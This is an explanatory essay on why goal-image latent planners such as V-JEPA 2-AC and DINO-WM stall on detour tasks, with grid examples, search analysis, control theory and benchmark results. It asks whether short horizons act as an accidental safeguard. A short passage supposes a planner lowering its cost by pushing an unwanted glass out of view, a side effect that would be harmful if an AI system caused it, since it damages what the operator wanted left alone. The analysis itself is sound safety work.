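# Stalling in short-horizon latent planners and whether it limits harmful behaviour

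## How does a planner choose actions from a goal image?

Some robot controllers receive their task as a photograph. An operator who wants a cup moved to a new place on a table gives the controller a picture of the cup already there, with no written instructions or demonstration. A neural network predicts how the scene in the controller's camera view would change after a given arm movement, and a search procedure looks for the movement whose predicted result best matches the picture. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this pairing of a learned predictive model with a planning algorithm a popular recent approach to physical tasks. Much of its appeal is that the same trained networks can be used for a new task as soon as someone takes a new photograph.

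Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested such a controller, V-JEPA 2-AC, on real robot arms in two laboratories. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, had built an earlier one and tested it in simulated mazes and on simulated objects. Both look only a short way ahead, which makes moving a cup harder because the arm has to reach the cup and close its gripper before the cup gets any nearer to its place in the goal image. Assran and colleagues therefore supplied two extra images, one of the gripper holding the cup and one of the cup near its destination. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) presents a series of intermediate images as the way to handle longer tasks. A planner of the same design never completed the task with the final image alone in the trials reported in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World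 Models* (2026).

An engineer will see stalling as a defect to fix. It may also matter for safety, because a controller that cannot work out how to fetch a cup may also be unable to work out a complex, destructive route to its goal. This raises the questions of whether a short planning horizon prevents drastic actions and, if so, whether it will still do so once planners can look further ahead. A *drastic action* is one with large or hard-to-reverse effects that the person who set the goal did not want, such as sweeping a shelf clear to make room for the cup. If a short horizon does prevent such actions, it is an *accidental safeguard*, meaning a limit on harm that comes from a weakness nobody designed as protection. Both answers depend on how the controller chooses each movement.

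### From two images to one number

Each decision starts with two images, the current camera view and the goal photograph. A neural network called an *encoder* turns each image separately into a long list of numbers, the image's *latent state*, or embedding. V-JEPA 2-AC divides the image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and describes each cell with 1,408 numbers, or about 360,000 in all. DINO-WM uses a 14 by 14 grid with 384 numbers per cell, or about 75,000 in all. The grid preserves information about where things are. When Zhou and colleagues replaced DINO-WM's grid with a single summary vector from the same encoder, success at pushing a block to a target fell from 90% to 44%.

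Neither team trained its encoder on the robot tasks. The V-JEPA 2 encoder has about a billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the latent representation of hidden parts of each clip. DINO-WM uses DINOv2, an existing image encoder. Both encoders are then frozen, meaning their weights don't change while the rest of the system learns.

The second network is the *world model*, which takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. For V-JEPA 2-AC, an action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for how far it opens or closes. Assran and colleagues trained this predictor, which has about 300 million parameters, on under 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. They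 used four-second clips at four frames per second. The clips had no labels for task or success, and they included failed attempts. Training reduced the error in the network's prediction of each next frame's latent state. A second part of the training objective fed the network's own prediction back into it to train it to predict two steps in a row.

DINO-WM's predictor is much smaller, at about 19 million parameters, and Zhou and colleagues trained a separate one for each simulated environment. Push-T is the most important environment for comparison. In it, a small pusher has to bring a T-shaped block, and itself, to a target pose. Its predictor was trained on 18,500 recordings, made by replaying expert demonstrations with varying amounts of noise. Because neighbouring frames look almost alike, each prediction skips ahead five simulator steps.

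To look further ahead, the planner feeds a predicted latent state back into the world model together with a second action, then a third, and so on. The number of steps it predicts before it scores the result is the *planning horizon*, written $T$. The score is the *latent distance*, the numerical difference between the predicted latent state after $T$ steps and the latent state of the goal photograph:

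$$C(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\lVert \hat z_T-z_g\rVert$$

Here $a_1,\dots,a_T$ are the candidate actions, $\hat z_T$ is the predicted latent state after the last action, and $z_g$ is the goal's latent state. The planner looks for the actions that minimize $C$.

V-JEPA 2-AC compares the last predicted state with the goal using the L1 distance, $\sum_i|\hat z_{T,i}-z_{g,i}|$, which adds up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. DINO-WM squares each difference before averaging, which ranks plans in the same order as the sum $\sum_i(\hat z_{T,i}-z_{g,i})^2$. Suppose one plan leaves a single number wrong by 3 and another leaves three numbers wrong by 1 each. The L1 distance is 3 for both plans. The squared distance is 9 for the first and 3 for the second, so a DINO-WM planner would favour several small mismatches over one large one. Neither formula includes the predicted states before the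 last one.

### One decision of the search

The planner cannot try every possible action, since each consists of seven continuous numbers. Both systems use the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which samples at random and then concentrates on the region where the best samples lay. A decision runs as follows with the settings Assran and colleagues used when they timed V-JEPA 2-AC, including a planning horizon of 1.

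1. For each of the seven numbers, the planner holds a bell curve of plausible values. All the curves start with a mean of zero and a variance of one. The planner draws 800 candidate actions from them.
2. The world model predicts the latent state that would follow each candidate. With a longer horizon, every candidate would be a sequence of actions and the model would predict the states one after another.
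3. The planner computes the latent distance between each predicted state and the goal.
4. It keeps the 10 candidates with the smallest distance and discards the other 790.
5. It moves and narrows the bell curves to fit those 10.
6. It draws 800 new candidates from the new curves, and repeats the cycle for 10 rounds in total.
7. The mean of the final curves becomes the chosen action. The arm executes it, the camera takes a new image, and the next decision begins from that image.

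The planner therefore predicts 8,000 outcomes to choose each action, which took 16 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. When Assran and colleagues ran the same kind of search on Cosmos, a world model that generates video, it took four minutes per action with a tenth of the samples. At that rate, a single pick-and-place attempt takes more than an hour.

Step 7 corrects for much of the method's inaccuracy. In one reaching task, Assran and colleagues plotted the cost over a range of possible movements. The gripper needed to move 10 cm to reach its goal, but the cost was lowest at about 5 cm in the same direction, so a search on that cost would choose a movement about half as long as needed. This error matters little, because the planner gets a fresh image after the arm has moved and can then cover part of the remaining distance. In the three reaching runs that Assran and colleagues tracked,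 the gripper came closer to its goal with every step and ended less than 4 cm away.

In *receding-horizon control*, a planner plans ahead, executes only the first action or the first few, and then plans again from the new observation. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) traces the use of this method in this line of work to a 2022 design by Yann LeCun, who co-authored the papers on both systems. Zhou and colleagues found that in a simulated pair of rooms joined by a door, DINO-WM reached 74% of its goals when it carried out a single plan without new observations, and 96% when it could replan.

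With a horizon of 1, a planner has only one action to execute. Planners with longer horizons differ in how much of each plan they execute before taking a new observation and replanning. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* ran V-JEPA 2-AC with a horizon of 6, but the arm still replanned after every action. In the same paper's Push-T runs at the original difficulty, DINO-WM executed all five predicted steps of a plan before replanning, and each attempt allowed time for two such plans.

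The search settings also vary and are not fixed properties of either world model. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026), for instance, planned over three steps with a DINO-WM model trained on the Droid recordings. The last column of the table gives the number of candidates multiplied by the number of rounds.

| Planner and source | Horizon (model steps) | Candidates per round | Kept | Rounds | Candidates per decision |
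|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, timed comparison (Assran and colleagues) | 1 | 800 | 10 | 10 | 8,000 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, real arm (*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*) | 6 | 2,400 | 20 | 15 | 36,000 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T (*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*) | 5 | 300 | 30 | 30 | 9,000 |
| DINO-WM, Droid-trained (*What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*) | 3 | 300 | 10 | 15 | 4,500 |

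The horizons are hard to compare across rows because the length of a model step varies. In Push-T, each model step covers five simulator steps, so a horizon of 5 reaches 25 simulator steps ahead. Zhou and colleagues chose Push-T test goals that can be reached in 25 simulator steps, so the planner in the third row can predict all the way to the goal from the start. V-JEPA 2-AC with a horizon of 1 predicts a single arm movement, and consecutive frames in its training clips are a quarter of a second apart.

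Assran and colleagues plan only one movement ahead because their tasks are "relatively greedy", meaning that the movement which most improves the match immediately is usually also a sensible step towards the goal. Longer horizons also worked reasonably well in their setup but took more time to compute. They note that much longer horizons are difficult because prediction errors accumulate when the model works from its own output, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Going from one step to six increases the numbers to choose from seven to 42.

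Assran and colleagues also limited the size of each movement when they planned with V-JEPA 2-AC, allowing the gripper to move at most about 13 cm per action. (Their paper describes the permitted region as an L1 ball of radius 0.075, which would allow only 7.5 cm. The 13 cm figure fits a limit of 7.5 cm along each of the three axes, since $7.5\times\sqrt3\approx13$.) They set the limit because large movements are rare in the training data and the model predicts them poorly, so any protection it gives is a by-product. The limit applies to each movement separately, and a pick-and-place attempt allows 18 movements, over which the gripper could in principle travel more than two metres.

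### Resemblance is all that the cost contains

The formula for $C$ has no term for damage, force, nearby people, or whether an effect can be undone. DINO-WM was also trained without reward or task information, which Zhou and colleagues present as an advantage because it keeps the model general. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes minimising the distance to the goal as the standard procedure for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), the family that includes V-JEPA 2-AC. These networks predict latent states instead of pixels. Some planners use a fuller formula. For block pushing and mazes, *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* uses some settings that score every predicted state and some that add a term for the machine's reading of its own position. These additions still measure only how far the machine is from the goal.

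The photograph gives some indirect protection. If the goal picture shows a glass next to the cup's new place, a plan that ends with the glass on its side scores worse, provided the world model predicts the fall, because the final scene no longer matches. But the cost is only a difference between two lists of numbers, so a fallen glass is measured on the same scale as a cup slightly out of place. How much the fallen glass adds to the cost depends on how much it changes the encoder's output. Assran and colleagues intend their encoder to capture the predictable parts of a scene and leave out unpredictable detail. Changes that don't alter the latent state, or that happen outside the camera's view, don't affect the cost.

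The same formula can also give a lower cost to plans that disturb an object nobody wants moved. If the operator took the goal picture when the table was clear and somebody has since put down a glass, the glass is a mismatch, and pushing it out of view would lower the cost, all else being equal. This follows from the formula, though neither team reports having seen it happen. The cost therefore discourages moving an object only if the goal picture happens to show that object in place. Otherwise, any restraint has to come from limits on which plans the search can find and score, such as the planning horizon.

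## Why does a short planning horizon trap the planner?

A short horizon can trap the planner in a *non-greedy task*, where the distance to the goal must increase for a while before it can decrease. For example, an arm that starts near a cup's destination must first move away from that destination to reach the cup. A small grid is enough to produce the trap, and it is easier to follow by hand than latent states with hundreds of thousands of numbers.

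An agent stands at (1,0) and its goal is (4,0). A wall fills the cells at $x=2$ from $y=-2$ to $y=2$. At each step the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays, and a move into the wall leaves it where it is. The planner predicts every move perfectly and checks every sequence of $T$ moves. It scores each sequence by the straight-line distance from the agent's final cell to the goal, and it keeps the agent still unless some sequence would end closer to the goal than the agent already is.

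Staying scores 3. The shortest way round the wall takes nine steps, and a mirror-image route of the same length runs underneath.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | (1,0) | (1,1) | (1,2) | (1,3) | (2,3) | (3,3) | (3,2) | (3,1) | (3,0) | (4,0) |
| Distance to goal | 3 | 3.16 | 3.61 | 4.24 | 3.61 | 3.16 | 2.24 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |

With a horizon of 5, the planner can plan as far as (3,3). That position is past the wall but 3.16 from the goal, so staying still scores better. The same is true for every shorter horizon. With a horizon of 6, the planner can reach (3,2), which scores 2.24, so it moves the agent up. The best available score then improves with each move, to 1.41 when the agent is at (1,1), 1 at (1,2) and 0 at (1,3).

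The starting cell is a *local minimum* for any horizon up to 5, because it scores better than every alternative the planner considers although a better one exists. The *least sufficient horizon* is the smallest horizon at which some plan scores better than staying put:

$$T^*=\min\{T:\ \min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} C(a_1,\dots,a_T)<C(\text{stay for }T\text{ steps})\}$$

Here $T^*=6$, although the goal is nine steps away, because the planner's horizon only has to reach a state beyond the detour that scores better than the present one.

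This makes the number of steps to the goal a poor guide to how much foresight a task needs. The horizon needed depends on how long the score stays worse than its current value. If the wall is one cell longer at each end, the shortest sufficient horizon rises from 6 to 8. If the goal moves instead from (4,0) to (10,0), the shortest sufficient horizon falls to 4, even though the goal is 15 steps away. Staying then scores 9, and the agent reaches a better score of 8.54 as soon as it stands above the wall at (2,3).

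However, a plan can score higher than staying put without leading to an escape. At (1,1), a one-step plan scores higher than staying, but that step leads back to (1,0). The trap also depends on how the planner breaks ties. With a horizon of 5, a plan that goes up one cell and comes back by the fifth step scores 3, the same as staying. A planner that chose between them at random might move up to (1,1) and replan from there, and it would then escape because (3,2) is only five steps away.

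### A good plan can exist without being found

A sufficient horizon only ensures that a better plan exists. With six steps and five choices at each, the grid allows $5^6=15{,}625$ sequences, and just two of them beat staying: up three times, right twice and down once, and its mirror image. V-JEPA 2-AC drew 800 candidates per round in its timed comparison. If a planner drew 800 sequences uniformly at random in the grid, the chance of including at least one of the two would be

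$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{2}{15{,}625}\right)^{800}\approx 0.10.$$

A longer horizon helps at first. At $T=7$, 30 of 78,125 sequences beat staying, and the chance that 800 draws include one rises to about 26%. But sequences that end on the goal are much rarer. At $T=9$, eight of 1,953,125 do, and 800 draws would include one about 0.3% of the time. Real searches face many more possibilities. In the longest Push-T runs of *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, the flat planner (one that searches over basic actions at a single time scale) looked 15 model steps ahead. Each model step contains five actions of two numbers, so the planner had to choose 150 numbers, and it tried 1,000 candidates in each of 20 rounds.

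Replanning can make up for an unlucky search, but not for a horizon that is too short. An agent with a 10% chance of finding the detour at each decision has about a 90% chance of setting off within 22 decisions. An agent with a horizon of 5 can replan indefinitely without finding a plan better than staying, so it stays put as long as ties go to staying.

In the cross-entropy method (CEM), an unlucky draw can affect later rounds, because each round concentrates on the sequences that scored well in the round before. In a grid version of CEM, the planner would hold a probability for each of the five moves at each of the six steps. In each round it would draw 800 sequences, keep the best 10, and set the probabilities to match them. Of the 15,625 possible sequences, 1,787 end back at (1,0) and score 3, so the first round would draw about 90 of these. In most cases all ten kept sequences would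 come from that group. If none of the ten began with a move up, the new probability of going up first would be zero, and no later round could draw the route over the top.

With continuous actions, CEM uses bell curves, which don't fall to exactly zero but can become too narrow to sample anything useful. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* blends each new variance with the previous one to avoid this premature collapse. This slows the narrowing, but the search still fits a separate curve to each number at each step, so the curves cannot represent that three moves up belong with a later move down. If the kept plans include equal numbers of routes over and under the wall, their average has no vertical movement, only two moves to the right. The planner executes that average, which pushes the agent against the wall.

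### When the distance or the prediction is wrong

The grid planner would not need to look six steps ahead if it had a better measure of distance. If it scored each cell by the number of steps to the goal along the route around the wall, the agent's starting cell would score 9 and the cell above it 8, so a horizon of 1 would be enough. The shortest horizon that works therefore depends on the distance measure as well as on the obstacle.

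Latent distance is a worse estimate of the number of remaining steps than straight-line distance, because it measures how similar two encoded images are. According to *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, this cost can have many local minima. Some may occur with no visible wall nearby. For example, a robot arm fills much more of the image than a cup. If the encoder's output changes roughly in proportion to the area affected, a misplaced arm will add more to the cost than a misplaced cup, even though the operator cares only about the cup.

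Distances between states that are far apart are also hard to learn. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* trained encoders so that the distance between two latent states would approximate the number of steps needed to get from one to the other, and gives two reasons why the result was probably inaccurate over long distances. The training data contained few examples that paired a state with a remote goal. The training target also discounted later steps, so a step far from the goal barely changed the target value. If every step counts for 0.98 times as much as the one before, getting from 100 steps away to 99 changes the value by only about 13.5% as much as the final step does. Small errors in the network can then reverse the ranking of two distant states, so the score is least reliable far from the goal, where a planner with a short horizon relies on it most.

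Prediction errors are a separate cause, because they accumulate when the world model works from its own output. If every step adds an error $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by $L$, the error after $T$ steps is

$$e_T=\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{T-1}).$$

With $L=1.2$, this is about $10\varepsilon$ after six steps and $87\varepsilon$ after sixteen. In the grid, an error of one cell is enough to hide the way out. If the model placed the end of the six-step detour too high, at (3,3) instead of (3,2), the detour would score 3.16, and staying would look better again. The opposite mistake can trap the agent at any horizon. If the model predicted that the agent could walk through the wall, the planner would push it to the right at every decision. Each new observation would show that the agent hadn't moved, but the same faulty prediction would produce the same plan.

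*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* measured how prediction errors accumulate on held-out robot recordings. The usual step-by-step model needed up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead. A second model, trained to cover the whole interval in one prediction, was less accurate up to one second ahead but more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds. Both models used the same latent space, so the step-by-step model was probably less accurate at longer range because it repeatedly predicted from its own output.

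The same paper also tested why V-JEPA 2-AC fails to move a cup or a box to a new place. Giving the flat planner a photograph of the gripper at the grasping point as an intermediate goal raised success from zero to 80% with the same networks. The paper concluded that the failure lay in planning and not in what the model had learned. The result shows that the predictions are good enough for each half of the task. It doesn't show which of the remaining causes was responsible, because the photograph at once shortens the horizon the task needs, makes the search easier and gives the planner a distance to the goal that falls more steadily. It also doesn't test whether the model could predict the whole movement accurately in one rollout.

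The researchers ran the flat planner five times on each of 27 pairs of start and goal, and for every pair, all five runs had the same outcome. If the failures were due to bad luck in the sampling, some of the repeated runs should have succeeded. The consistent outcomes fit better with a horizon that is too short or a misleading distance, although they would also fit a search that narrows in the same wrong direction every time.

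### Dithering close to the goal

A planner can also stall where no obstacle exists, if the goal is nearer than the horizon and the cost covers only the last predicted state. Suppose the agent is on open ground, two cells to the left of its goal, and the planner looks five steps ahead. A plan that moves right twice and then waits ends on the goal and scores 0. A plan that waits three times and then moves right twice also scores 0, so the cost does not favour arriving earlier.

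Altogether, 90 five-step sequences end on the goal. Of these, 40 begin with a move towards it, 22 begin by waiting, and 28 begin with a move sideways or away. A planner that picked one of the 90 at random and carried it out in full would always arrive. In receding-horizon control, however, the planner may execute only the first move before it plans again. It then has five new steps and can put off the approach again. The result is *dithering*, in which each plan reaches the goal but the agent may take a long time to get there because the planner keeps replacing the plan.

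An arm that can make movements of any size would dither less visibly, because it would keep moving towards the goal in smaller and smaller steps without quite reaching it. Averaged over the 90 sequences, the first move covers 0.4 of a cell, or one fifth of the distance to the goal. If a planner with a horizon of 5 executed the average of its successful plans, it would cover about a fifth of the remaining distance at every decision, and about 11% of the original distance would be left after ten decisions.

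Some planners of this type avoid the problem. With a horizon of 1, the planner has no later step to postpone the movement to. The Push-T planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* executes five model steps before replanning and shortens its horizon when fewer steps remain in the attempt, so its last plan has to reach the goal before the attempt ends. The V-JEPA 2-AC runs in that paper used a horizon of 6 and replanned after every action, a combination that permits dithering. But dithering cannot explain why those runs failed to fetch the cup, because it begins only when the goal can be reached within the horizon.

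### Standing still, oscillating and finishing the wrong job

Reports of failure often count only whether the object reached its place. Three quite different outcomes can lie behind the same zero.

The agent may stand still, which leaves its surroundings unchanged. The grid planner does this with a horizon of 5 when it breaks ties in favour of staying.

The planner may also oscillate. One example is the grid planner that has a horizon of 6, draws 800 random sequences and follows the best one. In about one decision in ten, it finds the detour and moves the agent up to (1,1), then searches again. From (1,1), 13 of the 15,625 possible sequences lead past the wall to a cell that scores below 3, and 800 draws include at least one of them about half the time. Otherwise, the best plan it draws usually ends back at (1,0), which scores 3, because lower scores are better and staying at (1,1) scores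 3.16. The agent may start the detour and turn back several times before it gets enough good draws in a row to pass the wall.

The third outcome is that the planner completes a wrong shortcut. Suppose the goal photograph shows the gripper holding the cup at its new place. To use made-up numbers, the arm's position initially accounts for 80 units of the latent distance and the cup's position for 20. Moving the empty gripper straight to the cup's destination cuts the distance from 100 to 20. Going to the cup first brings no such reduction until the gripper has closed on the cup and started back. A planner with a short horizon will therefore choose the shortcut, and the latent distance will fall steadily at every step.

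The planner's own actions have now deepened the trap by increasing the least sufficient horizon. Any movement back towards the cup raises the cost above 20, and the cost falls below 20 only when the arm has gone all the way to the cup and brought it most of the way back. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* describes this kind of failure as getting trapped in "greedy shortcuts". The arm has crossed the table and could have knocked something over on the way, though an observer who saw it only at the end, motionless, might conclude that it had never moved.

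### Older robots met the same traps

Mobile robots were getting stuck in this way decades before V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM. In the 1980s, many of them steered by *potential fields*, in which an imaginary force pulled the robot towards its target, other forces pushed it away from obstacles, and the sum set its direction. *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Koren and Borenstein, 1991) describes trap situations caused by local minima as perhaps the best-known problem with the method. For instance, a robot that drives into a U-shaped obstacle can reach a dead end and keep repeating the same motions.

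A potential-field robot closely resembles the grid case, since it also follows whatever looks best from where it is. But its obstacles enter the calculation as forces, which can create other traps. At a doorway, the forces from the two sides can add up to a push straight back, so the robot turns away from a gap it could fit through. A latent planner has no such repelling force, and walls affect its choices only through the world model's predictions.

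Koren and Borenstein treated oscillation as a separate problem with its own cause. CARMEL's steering took time to respond, and its computer updated the forces at intervals. In their narrow-corridor experiment, the two delays added up to 0.365 seconds, during which the robot travelled about 29 cm at full speed. When one wall jutted out, CARMEL swerved, overcorrected and eventually collided. Their analysis shows that higher speed and longer delays make this instability more likely. It can happen without a local minimum, whereas the grid agent oscillates because its searches find the detour at one decision and miss it at the next. An observer therefore can't tell from back-and-forth movement alone whether a robot lacks foresight.

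They used a second, global planner to get the robot out of traps. The local planner monitored the robot's path, and when it detected a trap, the global planner used the available information to work out a new route. They had tried rules of thumb instead but abandoned them because the resulting paths were likely to be poor. They eventually gave up potential fields altogether, mainly because of the oscillations.

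Control theorists have approached the question from the other side and asked when a planner with a limited horizon is sure to reach its target. *Model predictive control* is another name for receding-horizon control. Many versions add a *terminal constraint*, which requires each plan to end in a state known to be safe or close to the target. Grüne (2007), in *Analysis and design of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes*, studied the simpler version without one. His planner adds up a running cost $\ell$ over all predicted steps, and his main condition is that from every starting state $x_0$ some sequence of actions keeps the cost at step $n$ below a shrinking bound, for example

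$$\ell_n\le C\sigma^n\,\ell^*(x_0),\qquad C\ge1,\quad 0<\sigma<1,$$

where $\ell^*(x_0)$ is the lowest immediate cost available at the start. The constant $C$ allows the cost to rise for a time. On the grid's detour it climbs from 3 to 4.24, so $C$ has to be greater than 1.41.

A sufficiently long horizon then guarantees progress. Let $V_N(x)$ be the lowest total cost of any plan of $N$ steps from state $x$, and let $x^+$ be the state after the planner executes its first action. Grüne looks for a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 such that

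$$V_N(x)\ge V_N(x^+)+\alpha\,\ell(x,u)$$

holds in every state, where $u$ is the executed action. If $\alpha$ is greater than zero, the total cost that the system will ever incur is at most $V_N(x)/\alpha$. The total is finite, so the system cannot go on paying a cost of 3 at every step forever. A trapped agent violates the condition: it pays 3, stays where it is and faces the same $V_N$ as before, which leaves no room for a positive $\alpha$. Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon*, derived an explicit formula for the value of $\alpha$ that the cost bound guarantees. It allows an engineer to check whether a given horizon is long enough, including for planners that execute several steps before they replan.

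These guarantees don't carry over directly to V-JEPA 2-AC or DINO-WM. Grüne's theory assumes the planner predicts the system exactly and finds the best plan within its horizon. It also assumes the cost is close to zero only near the target and grows with distance from it. A latent planner can violate each of these assumptions, in addition to having too short a horizon.

The theory also sums over the whole plan, which in the grid means adding up the distances to the goal at all future steps. Waiting near the goal then adds to the total at every step, and the dithering described above disappears. But the total also includes every step of the detour. Over seven steps, the route round the wall totals 21.43 and staying totals 21. The detour first has the lower total at eight steps, with 22.43 against 24, so the shortest sufficient horizon rises from 6 to 8. Grüne also allows extra weight on the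 last predicted state. With a weight of 4, six steps are enough again.

The horizon doesn't have to be equally long everywhere. *Horizon Adaptation for Nonlinear Model Predictive Controllers with guaranteed Degree of Suboptimality* (2011) sets out to show that a controller can stay stable without using the worst-case horizon from every starting state. In the grid, the agent needs six steps of foresight at (1,0) but only one at (3,3), where every step along the route brings it closer. The same paper warns that without terminal constraints a system "might run into a dead end". This is a problem of feasibility, in which the system enters a state where no action satisfies its limits, like a vehicle that detects a barrier too late to brake. Grüne's *NMPC without terminal constraints* proves that some planners can avoid dead ends without added terminal constraints. Where those proofs don't apply,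 a horizon too short to find a way round a wall may also be too short to keep the machine out of a dead end.

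## On which goals do these planners fail in practice?

These planners do well when the gripper can approach its goal directly. Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2-AC a single photograph of the gripper at a new position, and the arm reached that position in all ten trials in each of their two laboratories. They plotted the function the planner minimizes for one of these tasks, and it was smooth and roughly bowl-shaped around its lowest point, so a search has few places to get stuck.

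The success rate was lower on tasks with objects. Given one goal image, V-JEPA 2-AC grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. When the gripper already held the object and only had to move it to a new position, it succeeded in 75% of trials with either one. Assran and colleagues attributed the differences between the objects to imprecise movements combined with the objects' shapes. The cup is easiest to pick up by the rim, with one finger inside, and a small error makes the gripper miss the rim. The box has more places to grip, but the fingers have to open wide enough.

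### Finding the door

Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM on 50 random start-goal pairs in each of several simulated environments. It reached 98% of the goals in Maze (steering a ball through a maze), 90% in Push-T, and 96% in Wall (the two rooms joined by a door).

Wall contains the kind of obstacle that trapped the grid agent. The start and goal lie in different rooms, so an agent that isn't level with the door has to move sideways, and sometimes away from the goal, before it can get closer. DINO-WM failed on only two of the 50 start-goal pairs. When Zhou and colleagues trained it on many positions of the wall and door and tested it on new ones, it still reached 82% of the goals. It reached only 34% in a variant of Push-T with new block shapes.

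A detour alone therefore doesn't defeat the method, but it does if the plan is too short to get past it or the search doesn't find it. In the Wall settings that Terver and colleagues adopted from DINO-WM, one plan covers 30 simulator steps, the full length of an attempt, so it can lead through the door and into the other room.

Terver and colleagues also ran the same DINO-WM model with several search methods, and success depended heavily on which one they used. The cross-entropy method (CEM) solved 64% of the Wall tasks, while gradient descent, which starts with one plan and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the cost, solved 0.1%. CEM tries hundreds of plans, and some may pass through the door by chance. When gradient descent starts with a plan that runs into the wall, small adjustments don't change the predicted result, so they don't bring the plan any nearer to the door.

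DINO-WM with CEM also scored lower with an obstacle in Metaworld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. It reached 45% of its goals without a wall and 35% when the arm had to get round one. The difference is about as large as the spread Terver and colleagues report for each score.

Terver and colleagues got 64% in Wall, well below the 96% that Zhou and colleagues found, mostly because the planner in the later study makes a single plan for the whole attempt and never corrects it. It does the same in Maze and Push-T. When Zhou and colleagues tested their planner this way, it reached 80% in Maze, 86% in Push-T and 74% in Wall, compared with 82%, 66% and 64% in the later study. The missing corrections account for the entire gap in Maze and about two thirds of it in Wall, but for little of it in Push-T. The later scores are also averaged over three training runs and the last ten epochs of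 each, so one unusually good network can't raise them much.

### Two photographs and a timetable

V-JEPA 2-AC picked up a cup and put it down in a new place in 80% of trials, succeeding eight times out of ten in both laboratories. It did the same with a box in 65% of trials, succeeding eight times out of ten in one laboratory and five in the other.

These results depended on the two extra images that Assran and colleagues supplied. The planner worked for four steps towards the image of the gripper holding the object, then for ten towards the image of the object near its destination, and finally for four towards the goal image. It switched images at fixed times, so it never had to detect that a stage was complete. If the gripper had failed to grasp the object in the first four steps, the planner would still have switched to the second image and tried to match it with the gripper empty.

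A person had therefore already solved the non-greedy part of the task by working out that the planner must reach the cup before heading to the destination, and how long each stage should take. Assran and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving pick-and-place without intermediate images as an example of a task that requires long-horizon planning.

V-JEPA 2-AC placed the box in 65% of pick-and-place trials but grasped it in only 25% of the trials that tested grasping alone, so the pick-and-place rate isn't simply the grasping rate multiplied by the carrying rate. This is odd, because it can't place a box without first grasping it. With 20 trials of each, chance could explain some of the difference. The two tests may also have used different starting positions or standards of success.

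The extra images don't help every controller. Assran and colleagues gave them to Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements, and it succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. Cosmos, a video-generating model they tested in one laboratory, never succeeded.

### The same planners with only the final image

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* removed the extra images, gave flat planners only the final goal, and used longer tasks than the original studies. For the mazes it used a third system, PLDM, a very small latent world model that learns its own encoder from maze images. The researchers trained PLDM on 25 layouts and tested it on 20 new ones.

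| Task | Flat planner | Goals tested | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, cup | V-JEPA 2-AC | 10 start–goal pairs, 5 runs each | 0% |
| Pick and place, box | V-JEPA 2-AC | the same 10 pairs, 5 runs each | 0% |
| Opening or closing a drawer | V-JEPA 2-AC | 7 tasks, 5 runs each | 30% |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 25, 50 and 75 simulator steps away | 84%, 55%, 17% |
| New mazes | PLDM | 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16 cells away | 100%, 84%, 44% |

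For pick-and-place, the paper gives a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 7.1%, which treats the 50 runs with each object as independent. But all five runs of each pair had the same outcome, so the repeats add little information. Zero successes on ten pairs would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31% on other pairs of the same kind. Even 31% is far below the 80% that Assran and colleagues reached with their extra images.

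The planner completed two of the seven drawer tasks in every run and the other five in none, which makes ten successes in 35 runs, or 29% before rounding. The two it completed, one opening and one closing task, needed only a straight push or pull. The others first needed a movement in a different direction, such as moving down before moving sideways. The type of object and the room were the same, so the comparison suggests that the need for a detour decided the outcome. However, there were only seven tasks, and they may have differed in other ways, such as how precisely the gripper had to meet the handle.

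In Push-T, the distance to the goal is the number of steps between two moments in a recording. The planner had twice that many simulator steps to reach goals 25 and 50 steps away, but only 125, rather than 150, for goals 75 steps away. The tighter limit may have lowered the score for the most distant goals, but it can't explain the drop from 84% to 55%. The planner's horizon grew with the distance, so its first plan could in principle reach the goal at every distance.

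When the researchers increased the flat Push-T model from 44 million to 98 million parameters, success fell from 55% to 35% at 50 steps and from 17% to 15% at 75. Success also falls with distance for controllers that aren't planners, so some of the difficulty lies in the tasks. The best of three controllers that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning fell from 55% at 25 steps to 20% at 75, slightly better than flat DINO-WM at 75 steps.

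The 44% success rate for the most distant maze goals is uncertain. In a comparison of model sizes, the same paper lists a flat PLDM planner at 63% for that distance, and at 85% instead of 84% for the middle one, without explaining the differences. Both sets of figures appear to describe the same network, since the comparison lists 54,000 parameters and the encoder and predictor used in the mazes have about 33,000 and 20,000. The hierarchical planner's scores are also identical in both places. The differences could come from a separate set of runs or from other search settings. The researchers tried between 70 and 4,000 samples and a range of horizons for the flat planner, but they don't say which settings produced the 63%. Success falls with distance on either figure, but the drop from the nearest goals to the most distant could be 37 or 56 points.

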